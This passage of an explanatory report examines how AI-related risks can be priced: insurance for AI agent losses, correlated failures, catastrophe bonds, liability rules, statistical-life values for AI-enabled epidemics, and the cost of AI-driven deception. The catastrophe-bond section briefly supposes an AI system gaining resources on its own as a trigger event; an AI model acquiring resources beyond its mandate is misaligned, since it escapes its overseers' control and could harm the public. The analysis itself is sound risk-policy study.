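Most of the large losses did not involve AI agents, so Xu and colleagues use the anchors only to judge how large losses can be, not how often agents cause them.

An insurer pays only part of a loss. Xu and colleagues calculate the expected claimable loss as

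p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a claim, S the size of the loss, D the deductible that the customer pays first, C the policy limit and ρ the share that the customer keeps. The factor v, between 0 and 1, reflects how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent. Suppose an agent has already caused a $10 million loss, so that p is 1. With a $100,000 deductible, a $5 million limit, a 10% customer share and v = 0.8, the claimable loss is $3.6 million. It would be the same for a $100 million loss, because both losses exceed the policy limit even after the deductible.

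In one of their examples, an agent changes a company's live database. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1%, the expected loss is $6,453 and the 95% ES is about $18,327. The premium is

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

The ES term makes up almost half of the price, so this insurer would be using a bank-style tail measure for an AI risk. The inputs are still assumptions. An expert reviewer who audited 300 cases accepted 295 of the proposed labels unchanged. This supports the reasoning behind the labels but cannot confirm the amounts. Xu and colleagues say their results are not final insurance rates. They also exclude agents that set their own goals or improve themselves, because such agents have no comparable histories.

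### Correlated failures and exclusions

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because the losses then average out across customers. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for business access to AI models. A defect in one company's model could therefore cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

Xu and colleagues prove that adding customers does not remove this risk. Let q be the probability of a shared failure, and suppose it raises the average claim from m₀ to m₁. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

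q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

If a shared failure has a 1% chance of raising the average claim from $1,000 to $100,000, the standard deviation stays near $9,850 per customer, about five times the expected claim of $1,990. (Fat tails can also defeat diversification, even without a shared failure.)

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to bring insurers back.

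Some insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. But Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still "silent", meaning it came from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI and are not priced for it. They recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying AI model for now, and they expect private markets to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion.

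When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the customer or the victims bear it, and the insurer's loss distribution omits it. Premiums and claims records therefore reflect only the losses that insurers have agreed to pay, and are a poor guide to society's losses, especially the largest ones.

Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's insurance may be insufficient and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm.

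Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. As a more concrete example from the same filing, Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that the company has given uncapped indemnities, or promises to bear other parties' losses. These add some external losses to Anthropic's own loss distribution, though the company still cannot pay more than it has.

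### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry, and insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors place money in a separate legal entity, and the developer makes yearly payments to them. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage. If none happens before the bond ends, the investors get it back. The essay calculates the yearly payment, as a share of the investors' money, as

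expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The multiple is the investors' reward for taking an uncertain risk. The essay assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, so developers would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could hold about $350 million to $500 million. $500 million is a thousandth of the $500 billion harm in the earlier example, although the essay suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

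The bond contract has to define the event, or trigger, that releases the money. A court award is an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would allow faster payment, but someone has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A third possible trigger is AI-related losses across the whole industry passing a set total. This comes closest to counting society's losses, but it requires deciding which losses AI caused, and it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over its competitors.

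The essay suggests combining triggers at first. A specified technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. Victims would still face the same problem of proof as in an ordinary lawsuit.

A traded bond would give AI catastrophe risk a market price, but the price would be hard to interpret. A yearly payment of 12% is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or with an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2. Both multiples are within the historical range the essay cites. Trout and colleagues add that AI developers know far more about the risk than investors do. The price would also reflect only what investors could lose, so harm beyond the bond's value would not affect it.

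### Strict liability and punitive damages

Changes to liability law could bring the developer's losses closer to society's. Under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the developer caused the harm, but no longer that it was careless. Some legal scholars favour strict liability for AI catastrophes, as already exists for nuclear power.

If the victims in the earlier example always won and the law compensated every kind of harm, the developer would owe $500 billion but still pay only $50 billion. Its expected loss would rise from $125 million to $500 million a year, a tenth of society's $5 billion.

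Punitive damages, which exceed the victims' actual losses, can raise the developer's expected payment to match smaller harms. If victims of a $1 billion harm have a one-in-four chance of winning, quadrupling the damages makes the expected payment $1 billion. This doesn't work for the $500 billion harm, because the developer is already paying everything it owns.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of Trout and colleagues' report, would instead expand punitive damages for near misses, incidents that could have become catastrophes. A developer can afford to pay damages for a near miss, so a court could increase them to cover some of the catastrophic risk the developer took.

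In the example, strict liability leaves an average of $4.5 billion a year in losses that the developer does not pay. If the developer has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, damages of $22.5 billion per near miss would cover the difference. If the chance is only 5%, the damages would have to be $90 billion, which is more than the developer owns. The method would work here only if near misses were at least nine times as common as catastrophes.

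The court would also need to know the probability of the catastrophe, which a loss distribution is supposed to provide. Even if the damages were exactly right, only the expected losses would match. The developer's 99% ES would be $50 billion, while society's would still be $500 billion. Punitive damages also make liability harder to insure, so some scholars would rather limit or ban them.

Another approach is to make more firms pay. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. If five AI developers with $50 billion each shared liability in the same way, victims could recover up to $250 billion, half of the harm in the example. Taxpayers would fund any government payment towards the other half, so the public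 would still bear that part of the loss.

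## Can mass deaths from AI misuse be priced with the value of a statistical life?

If someone used AI to help start an epidemic, most of the harm would be deaths rather than repair bills or lost income. An analyst could include those deaths in a dollar loss distribution by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which many governments use to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. The VSL is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that add up to one expected death prevented.

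### How economists estimate the VSL

*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, contains a simple example from the New York Times. Suppose employers must pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. If other people feel the same way about risk, 1,000 of them would together give up $1 million to avoid a danger that would kill one of them on average:

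VSL = payment per person / change in each person's risk = $1,000 / 0.001 = $1 million

Researchers usually estimate the payment from data on many workers. As *Risk without reward* (2023) describes, they fit an equation of roughly this form:

ln(wage) = a + b × fatality risk + effects of age, education and so on

The coefficient b measures how much extra workers in riskier jobs earn compared with similar workers in safer ones. Suppose pay rises by 2% for each additional yearly death per 10,000 workers. Someone earning $71,000 then receives $1,420 for the extra risk, and dividing that by 1/10,000 gives a VSL of $14.2 million.

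This doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, derive the VSL for a person with wealth w and a probability p of dying. Let u(w) be her utility if she lives and v(w) the utility of the same wealth if she dies, for example to her heirs. Her expected utility is (1 − p)u(w) + pv(w). The VSL is the rate at which she could trade wealth for a lower p and be no better or worse off:

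VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + pv′(w)]

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what a person loses by dying divided by the value to her of one more dollar. Each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to her as she spends money on safety, so the VSL holds only for small changes in risk. One study that Martin and Pindyck cite estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. People can't pay more than they have, but there may be no sum that would persuade them to accept certain death.

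The VSL also differs from what a court would make an AI developer pay. Viscusi points out in *Pricing Lives* that court awards and insurance payouts put a value on lives already lost, while government agencies use the VSL for future risks.

Some critics reject the wage evidence altogether. According to the blog post, which follows the economist Peter Dorman's work, there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways that affect wages, and workers with little bargaining power may have to accept the danger without extra pay. Estimates from other kinds of behaviour provide a partial check. Martin and Pindyck list estimates of $9 million to $11 million from the prices of used cars with and without airbags, and $3 million to $4 million from the bonuses that persuade soldiers to re-enlist. These estimates support a value in the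 millions of dollars but are too far apart to give a precise one.

### Official values and the dispute over children

The March 2026 update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has used the same method since 2013 and adjusts only for prices and real incomes, so the 56% increase does not reflect new evidence about how people value risk.

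US agencies have generally used the same value of a statistical life for all ages. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value at $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. It intended the higher value for sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on an assumption. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single value.

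In a Federal Register notice (2026), the commission criticised the evidence behind the doubling. The evidence came from four survey-based studies, whose respondents included parents in Milan and Orlando, and it concerned deaths from illness rather than from dangerous products. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the commission had relied on, had warned that the size of the difference between children and adults was uncertain. The commission also objected that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday, and that the doubling could look like a way to exaggerate the benefits of new rules.

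The withdrawn guidance would have raised the loss assigned to an epidemic that killed 100,000 children from $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion. Any VaR or ES calculated only from those deaths would also have doubled, even though the epidemic and its probability had not changed.

### An epidemic that kills 100,000 people

At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1.42 trillion. The probability of such a loss has to come from expert elicitation, because no AI-enabled epidemic has happened.

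The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

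In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The next table assumes that each year brings either exactly 100,000 deaths or none.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
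|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | $4.3 billion | $0 | $426 billion |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | $21.3 billion | $1.42 trillion | $1.42 trillion |
| AI helps non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | $17.8 billion | $1.42 trillion | $1.42 trillion |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | $5.7 billion | $0 | $568 billion |

As with the computer worms, VaR jumps once the probability passes 1%. ES rises steadily up to that point and then stops, because the table includes no outcome worse than 100,000 deaths. Only the expected loss differs between probabilities of 1.25% and 1.5%. It also puts the value of the safeguards at about $12 billion a year, which a government could compare with their cost. Agencies normally use the VSL for a similar purpose.

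The condition for the 1.5% forecast has already been met. Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test, according to NTI's winter 2025–26 review, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

Even so, a later survey produced lower forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters about a laboratory trial with 153 novices. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with access to AI completed three core tasks in reconstructing a virus, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet.

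After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would put the 99% expected shortfall at $284 billion. They said their median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The completed trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

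The questions in the two surveys differed slightly. Parry and colleagues counted outbreaks that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies $10 million per death if they regarded the two thresholds as equally bad. They also counted laboratory accidents, so even a correct forecast would overstate the risk from deliberate misuse.

Forecasters disagreed far more about the probability than economists do about the VSL. A quarter of the forecasters in the first round put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Those two probabilities give ES values of $7.1 billion and $1.42 trillion, a 200-fold difference. The VSL estimates from cars and soldiers differ by a factor of about four.

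### How the VSL can decide whether a risk counts as severe

An epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people might kill many more. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, and a range of 100,000 to 10 million. At $14.2 million per death, 2.5 million deaths come to $35.5 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. If such an epidemic has a probability of 0.3%, the 99% ES would be about $10.7 trillion, compared with $426 billion for 100,000 deaths.

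Righetti's model resembles the cyberattack models described earlier. It starts with the number of people who have relevant training and multiplies that by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection and would want to try. It then multiplies by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths it would cause. He estimates that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody took new precautions. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

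He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $8.75 million each, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure, for a total of roughly $100 billion a year. OpenAI's safety framework also uses $100 billion to define severe harm. At $14.2 million per death, the total would be about $170 billion. At $8 million, it would be $96 billion, just below OpenAI's threshold. A developer could therefore move this risk across its own threshold by choosing a different agency's VSL.

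Both of his death totals are medians from a simulation with a very lopsided distribution. An expected loss requires the mean, which would be higher.

### When the risk to each person is no longer small

A 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths, spread over 340 million Americans, gives each person about a one-in-a-million risk of dying. At the official VSL, each would pay about $12.50 a year to remove that risk, and these payments add up to the $4.3 billion expected loss. The VSL suits this calculation because each person's risk is small and the payment is affordable.

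VaR and ES are harder to justify this way, because they describe the loss in a bad year, when the epidemic has already happened. With 100,000 deaths, each American's risk in such a year is about one in 3,400, and the loss is roughly $4,200 per person. Many people could still pay that. But if the epidemic killed 1% of the population, each person would have to pay $142,000 by the same calculation, and at 10% they would have to pay $1.42 million, which is more than most people own.

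Applying the VSL to all 340 million Americans gives about $4.8 quadrillion, far more than the nation's wealth. Martin and Pindyck did the same calculation with a lower VSL and got about $3 quadrillion, nearly four times the present value of US economic output over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when very many lives are at stake.

Their alternative is to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. If a catastrophe kills a share φ of the population, the fall in everyone's consumption that would reduce welfare by the same amount is

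equivalent fall = 1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))

Here s is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and they set it to 7. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If η is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/(1 + 7φ).

| Share of population killed | Sum of VSLs, relative to total lifetime consumption | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption |
|---|---|---|
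| 0.03% (about 100,000 Americans) | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% (roughly the 1918 influenza) | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% |

The two methods agree for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths, so the $1.42 trillion figure holds under both. They diverge as the share of the population killed grows, and the equivalent fall in consumption always stays below 100%. Martin and Pindyck put an American's lifetime consumption at about $1.6 million. On that basis, an epidemic that killed 5% of today's population would cost $190 trillion by adding up VSLs and about $141 trillion by their method, or about $116 trillion with η at 4.

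The method has its own weaknesses. It treats everyone as identical and assumes survivors consume as much as before, although an epidemic can also damage the economy. It also makes the VSL rise in proportion to wealth, whereas estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite suggest a 10% rise in income increases the VSL by only 5% to 6%.

Martin and Pindyck also estimate willingness to pay, measured as the share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate a risk. For severe pandemics that occur once in 50 years on average and kill about 4% of the population, their estimate is around 10%. About 40% of this willingness to pay exists only because people also face the risk of economic disasters, which could make them poorer and any further loss more harmful.

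The willingness to pay to eliminate economic disasters alone is about 23%. Adding the two gives 33%, but in the model society would pay less than 31% to eliminate both, because each payment leaves less to spend on the other. Banks, by contrast, add their capital requirements for different risks. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describes a society facing five possible catastrophes, each worth the cost of averting on its own, where the best policy may be to avert only three. When risks are this large, a regulator cannot decide which to reduce by comparing each one's measured loss with the cost of preventing it.

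### Deaths in poorer countries

Epidemics cross borders, and the VSL differs between countries. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, report estimates of around $10 million for the United States and generally lower ones elsewhere, because the VSL rises with income. Analysts can adjust a US figure with

local VSL = US VSL × (local income / US income)^e

where e, the income elasticity, says how strongly the VSL responds to income. For a country with a tenth of US income, an elasticity of 0.55 gives about $4 million and an elasticity of 1 gives $1.42 million. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people there would therefore count as a loss of $400 billion or $142 billion, compared with $1.42 trillion in the United States.

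Poorer people can pay less to avoid a risk, but that doesn't mean they value their lives less. Many people would find the resulting ranking of epidemics morally unacceptable. An analyst can avoid this ranking by using one value worldwide, but that value would no longer measure what the people at risk would pay.

### Do deaths that occur together count for more?

Multiplying deaths by the VSL gives the same loss for one epidemic that kills 100,000 people as for 100,000 accidents that each kill one person. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) examine whether society should pay extra to avoid deaths that happen together. They call someone catastrophe averse if, among risks with the same expected number of deaths, that person prefers the one whose death toll varies less.

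Most of the evidence suggests that people do not consider deaths in a single disaster worse than the same number in separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about risks to others. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. In one of the studies, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

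Such a preference can be reasonable. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. If each takes a different aircraft, one will certainly die and the others will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all survive. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Concentrating deaths can also be fairer, since everyone shares the same fate. But some of the results may reflect people's inability to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths.

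These studies are poor guides to an AI-enabled epidemic. Most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers often depended on the wording or the type of hazard. A study of power generation that included nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while one of road accidents found the opposite. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times worse than losing 200. At that scale, the survivors might also lose the hospitals, food supplies and government they depend on. An analyst could count those losses separately instead of raising the value placed on each death.

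People may also pay more to avoid particular kinds of death, even when only one person dies. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, suggest that dread, uncertainty and lack of control could double the appropriate VSL for terrorism. If the same doubling applied to a deliberate epidemic, the loss for 100,000 deaths would rise to $2.84 trillion. Rheinberger and Treich mention a similar argument by Viscusi, that people might pay a premium to avoid catastrophes because their probabilities are small and very uncertain.

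One way to include a premium or discount is to replace the number of deaths d with d^γ before multiplying by the VSL. A γ above 1 gives large events more weight, and a γ below 1 gives them less. Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84 in a study of road accidents. With that value, 100,000 simultaneous deaths would count as about 15,800, or $225 billion. With a γ of 1.2, they would count as a million, or $14.2 trillion. The road study concerned one to six deaths a year, so it cannot justify the lower figure for an epidemic, and no study of comparable events supports the higher one.

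Some European regulators limit how often accidents of each size may occur. These limits are catastrophe averse if the permitted frequency falls faster than the number of deaths rises. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory.

The choice of risk measure has a similar effect. Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The figures below use $14.2 million per death.

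| Problem | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | $2.84 billion | $2.84 billion | $2.84 billion |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | $2.84 billion | $5.68 billion | $5.68 billion |
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | $2.84 billion | $0 | $284 billion |

The three problems have the same expected loss. Measured by ES, the third is 100 times as serious as the first, while VaR does not reflect it at all. An analyst who uses ES therefore gives extra weight to deaths that occur together, even without adding a premium to the VSL. Most of the people in these studies did not want regulators to give such deaths extra weight.

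## Can damage to public knowledge and trust be priced?

Before pricing damage to public knowledge and trust, an analyst has to decide what to measure. Nothing about this damage is as easy to count as the deaths in an epidemic, which an analyst can multiply by a value per death.

AI can damage public knowledge and trust by making mass deception easier, since one person can use it to produce thousands of convincing false articles, voices or videos. Once people know this, they may stop believing authentic evidence too, and a politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the recording. People who rely on the same few AI systems for information also share those systems' mistakes. Elections are weakened if voters hold false beliefs about the candidates or no longer believe the official count.

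Recent figures show low trust but provide little evidence of how much AI has contributed to it. Allitt (2025) reports in *Why it's more important than ever to have a strong brand* that 70% of people believe leaders in business, government and the media deliberately mislead them, and that trust in all kinds of news sources has fallen. Both could have causes other than AI, and some of those people may be right about their leaders. The technology company Sopra Steria (2026) estimates that AI has increased the economic impact of disinformation by 15% to 20%, but most of the impact it counts is financial, such as fraud and fake product reviews.

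Economists have three main ways to price something that nobody buys or sells. They ask people what they would pay for it, pay people to give it up, or trace its effects on things that have prices.

### Asking people what they would pay

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off the coast of Alaska. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many cared about it, and their purchases couldn't show how much. The state of Alaska therefore funded a survey, which found that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill (Carson, 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). Another study put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. An informed public is a similar kind of good, since people benefit from having well-informed neighbours without paying for it.

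Surveys of this kind describe a government programme, state what it would cost each household and ask whether the respondent would vote for it. Research sponsored by Exxon concluded that the method was unreliable, and the US government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine it. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) took several of the criticisms seriously. In one study, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. In experiments with real money, fewer people contributed than had said they would.

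Under the panel's strict guidelines, interviewers should remind respondents of other uses for their money and check that they understand and believe the description of the programme. Where a design choice is unclear, researchers should take the option that gives the lower value. The panel concluded that a survey done this way was reliable enough to be "the starting point" for a court assessing damages.

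Jo, Park and colleagues (2021) applied the method to false news in *Estimating cost of fighting against fake news during catastrophic situations*. In May 2020 they asked 525 South Koreans about a public fact-checking system that would warn readers of unreliable news during national disasters. The average household would pay 10,652 won (about $9) a year in extra income tax for five years, and 46% would pay nothing. The researchers expected 11.3 million households to pay, which would bring the total to about $104 million a year. They also converted the five annual payments into a perpetual one of 22.76 billion won a year. They gave this as $196 million, but at their own exchange rate it is $19.6 million.

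These amounts measure the value of one remedy, which can be far below the cost of the harm. A household that expects fact-checking to fail will offer little for it, however much damage false news does. To price epistemic damage from AI, researchers would have to ask survey respondents to value a programme that restored public knowledge to what it would have been without AI, and respondents would have to believe it could work.

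### Paying people to give something up

Survey respondents have no money at stake when they answer, so some economists run experiments with real payments. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The smallest payment a person accepts measures what the service is worth to them. Users who left knew less about the news than those who stayed, but their political views were less polarised. Even with these results, an analyst would have to decide whether Facebook's effect on public knowledge was good or bad overall before pricing it.

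Individual payments can also mislead when people use a service mainly because others do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram. Both platforms made the students better off by the standard measure, which assumes that everyone else stays, but worse off when the measure also included the harm to people who are left out.

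A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Give a student's situation a value of $0 if nobody uses the platform, −$20 if everybody does, and −$70 if everybody does except her:

payment she demands to leave alone = −$20 − (−$70) = $50

payment she would make for everyone to leave = $0 − (−$20) = $20

For 1,000 such students, the standard measure gives a benefit of $50,000, while the collective one gives a loss of $20,000.

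Researchers could run the same experiment with AI chatbots or feeds of AI-generated videos. The payments would reflect everything about the product, including the time it saves and the enjoyment it brings, so researchers couldn't use them to isolate the part due to epistemic damage. Someone who trusts a misleading chatbot may also demand as much to give it up as someone who trusts an accurate one.

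### Tracing the effects on the economy

The third method uses economic data instead of asking people about their beliefs. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) compared countries that became democracies with similar countries that did not, and estimated that democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run.

Suppose that losing democracy has the opposite effect. An economy roughly the size of the United States' would eventually produce $25 trillion a year instead of $30 trillion, a loss of $5 trillion a year. If AI-driven deception raised the probability of losing democracy by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year once the full effect had arrived. An increase of one percentage point would bring the expected loss to $50 billion a year.

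The answer depends on the probability, which the research on growth does not estimate. That research also compares whole political systems, so it does not measure the loss when voters are less informed for decades in a country that remains a democracy. People also value democracy for reasons other than income, which GDP leaves out.

The method works better when the chain of causes is short. ScienceUpFirst's *Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States $2 billion from hospitalizations* cites modelling research estimating that misinformation also led to about 45,000 avoidable deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, those deaths add $639 billion, about 320 times the hospital costs. The estimate still depends on how many people would have accepted a vaccine if they had never seen false claims about it, which nobody observed. It also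 prices only what people did because of false beliefs, not any lasting loss of trust in doctors.

### Where the $78 billion figure comes from

The most widely repeated estimate of the cost of false news is $78 billion a year worldwide. Serrano's *What's the real cost of disinformation for corporations?*, published in July 2025, attributed the figure to a 2019 study. By December, Allitt was presenting the same figure as the current yearly cost of an "erosion of truth" that AI had "supercharged".

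The total, a sum of seven amounts, comes from *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019), which the economist Roberto Cavazos produced for the cybersecurity company CHEQ. It came out three years before ChatGPT.

| Component | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | $39 billion | 0.05% of the value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | Cost of bad advice to US retirement savers |
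| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | Forecast size of the social media management market in 2022 |
| Health misinformation | $9 billion | Cost of vaccine-preventable disease among US adults |
| Platform safety | $3 billion | Twitter's revenue in 2018 |
| Political spending | $400 million | 2% of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $250 million | Advertising revenue of extremist and disinformation websites, rounded up from $235 million |

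Several of these amounts measure something other than the cost of false news. The White House published the $17 billion figure in 2015 as the yearly cost of conflicts of interest among financial advisers, who may recommend funds that pay them more. The health figure matches the one in *Modeling The Economic Burden Of Adult Vaccine-Preventable Diseases In The United States* (2016), which covers everyone who fell ill, whatever their reason for not being vaccinated. Influenza made up 65% of that figure (Gallagher, 2016, *Unvaccinated adults cost US $7.1 billion*), and many people skip a flu vaccine without having read anything false. For reputation management, CHEQ used the forecast size of a broader market.

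The table includes Twitter's revenue because Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook spent more than that on safety, but Facebook's safety work covers much besides false news. The 2% for political spending is rounded down from a finding that 2.6% of hard-news articles late in the 2016 US campaign were false, but a share of articles is a weak guide to a share of campaign budgets.

Without the amounts for financial advice, disease and reputation management, the total falls to about $43 billion, nearly all of it from stock market losses. CHEQ's report describes these as a potential loss of "up to 0.05%" of market value, but counts that maximum as an actual loss every year. Cavazos told Institutional Investor, in *Fake News Creates Real Losses*, that the stock market estimate came from a simulation based on past cases and was a "lower bound".

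The report's largest past case is from December 2017, when ABC News wrongly reported that Donald Trump's former adviser Michael Flynn would testify against him. US shares fell by $341 billion within half an hour, and the loss had shrunk to $51 billion by the time ABC corrected the story. MediaPost's *Do Not Conflate Mistakes With Fake News* objected that this was an honest mistake by journalists, and CHEQ's own definition requires intent to deceive. A temporary fall in prices is also mostly a transfer from investors who sell at the bottom to those who buy from them and gain the same amount when prices recover.

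CHEQ lists damage to trust in democracy, markets and the news as an indirect cost but includes nothing for it in the $78 billion total. The total does include large costs that false news did not cause, so it could be too high or too low.

Sopra Steria's *The global economic impact of disinformation* gives a more recent estimate of $417 billion for 2024, with a range of $356 billion to $516 billion, based on existing studies, documented cases and modelling. Of the $417 billion, $227 billion is consumer spending influenced by fake reviews. Someone who pays $50 for a kettle worth $40 because of a fake review has lost $10, but the whole $50 is influenced spending. Leaving out the reviews would reduce the central estimate to $190 billion, far below the bottom of the range, so the choice of what to count affects the estimate more than the uncertainty expressed in the range. Political and social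 costs together come to $24 billion, about 6% of the total.

### Why deception is harder to price than an oil spill

People who have been deceived do not know it, so they cannot report how much they lost. In *Fake News*, Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024) showed about 2,400 Americans 20 headlines, half of them false. Although 83% of the participants rated their ability to recognise false news as good or very good, the average participant judged only 62% of the headlines correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. Halfway through, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants how they were doing. Those who learned that they had done worse than they thought became willing to spend more of a hypothetical $1,000 budget on insurance against misinformation. The feedback raised the measured price of the harm they faced, although the harm had not changed.

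Pricing the damage also requires a baseline to measure it against. Researchers can compare a coast after an oil spill with its earlier condition, but nobody knows what people would believe today without AI, which can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Trust also has no obviously correct level, since losing trust in a dishonest source is an improvement. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* found no agreed framework for measuring the impact of foreign states' influence campaigns, even though that is a much narrower problem.

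The damage is usually gradual and spread across many people. Frequency-severity models need separate events to count, which a slow decline in trust doesn't provide. One person's false belief about a vaccine or an election can also harm her neighbours more than it harms her, so adding up what each person would pay to avoid being deceived misses much of the loss. If people value true beliefs the way they valued the birds, they might offer the same amount to prevent 2,000 false stories as to prevent 200,000.

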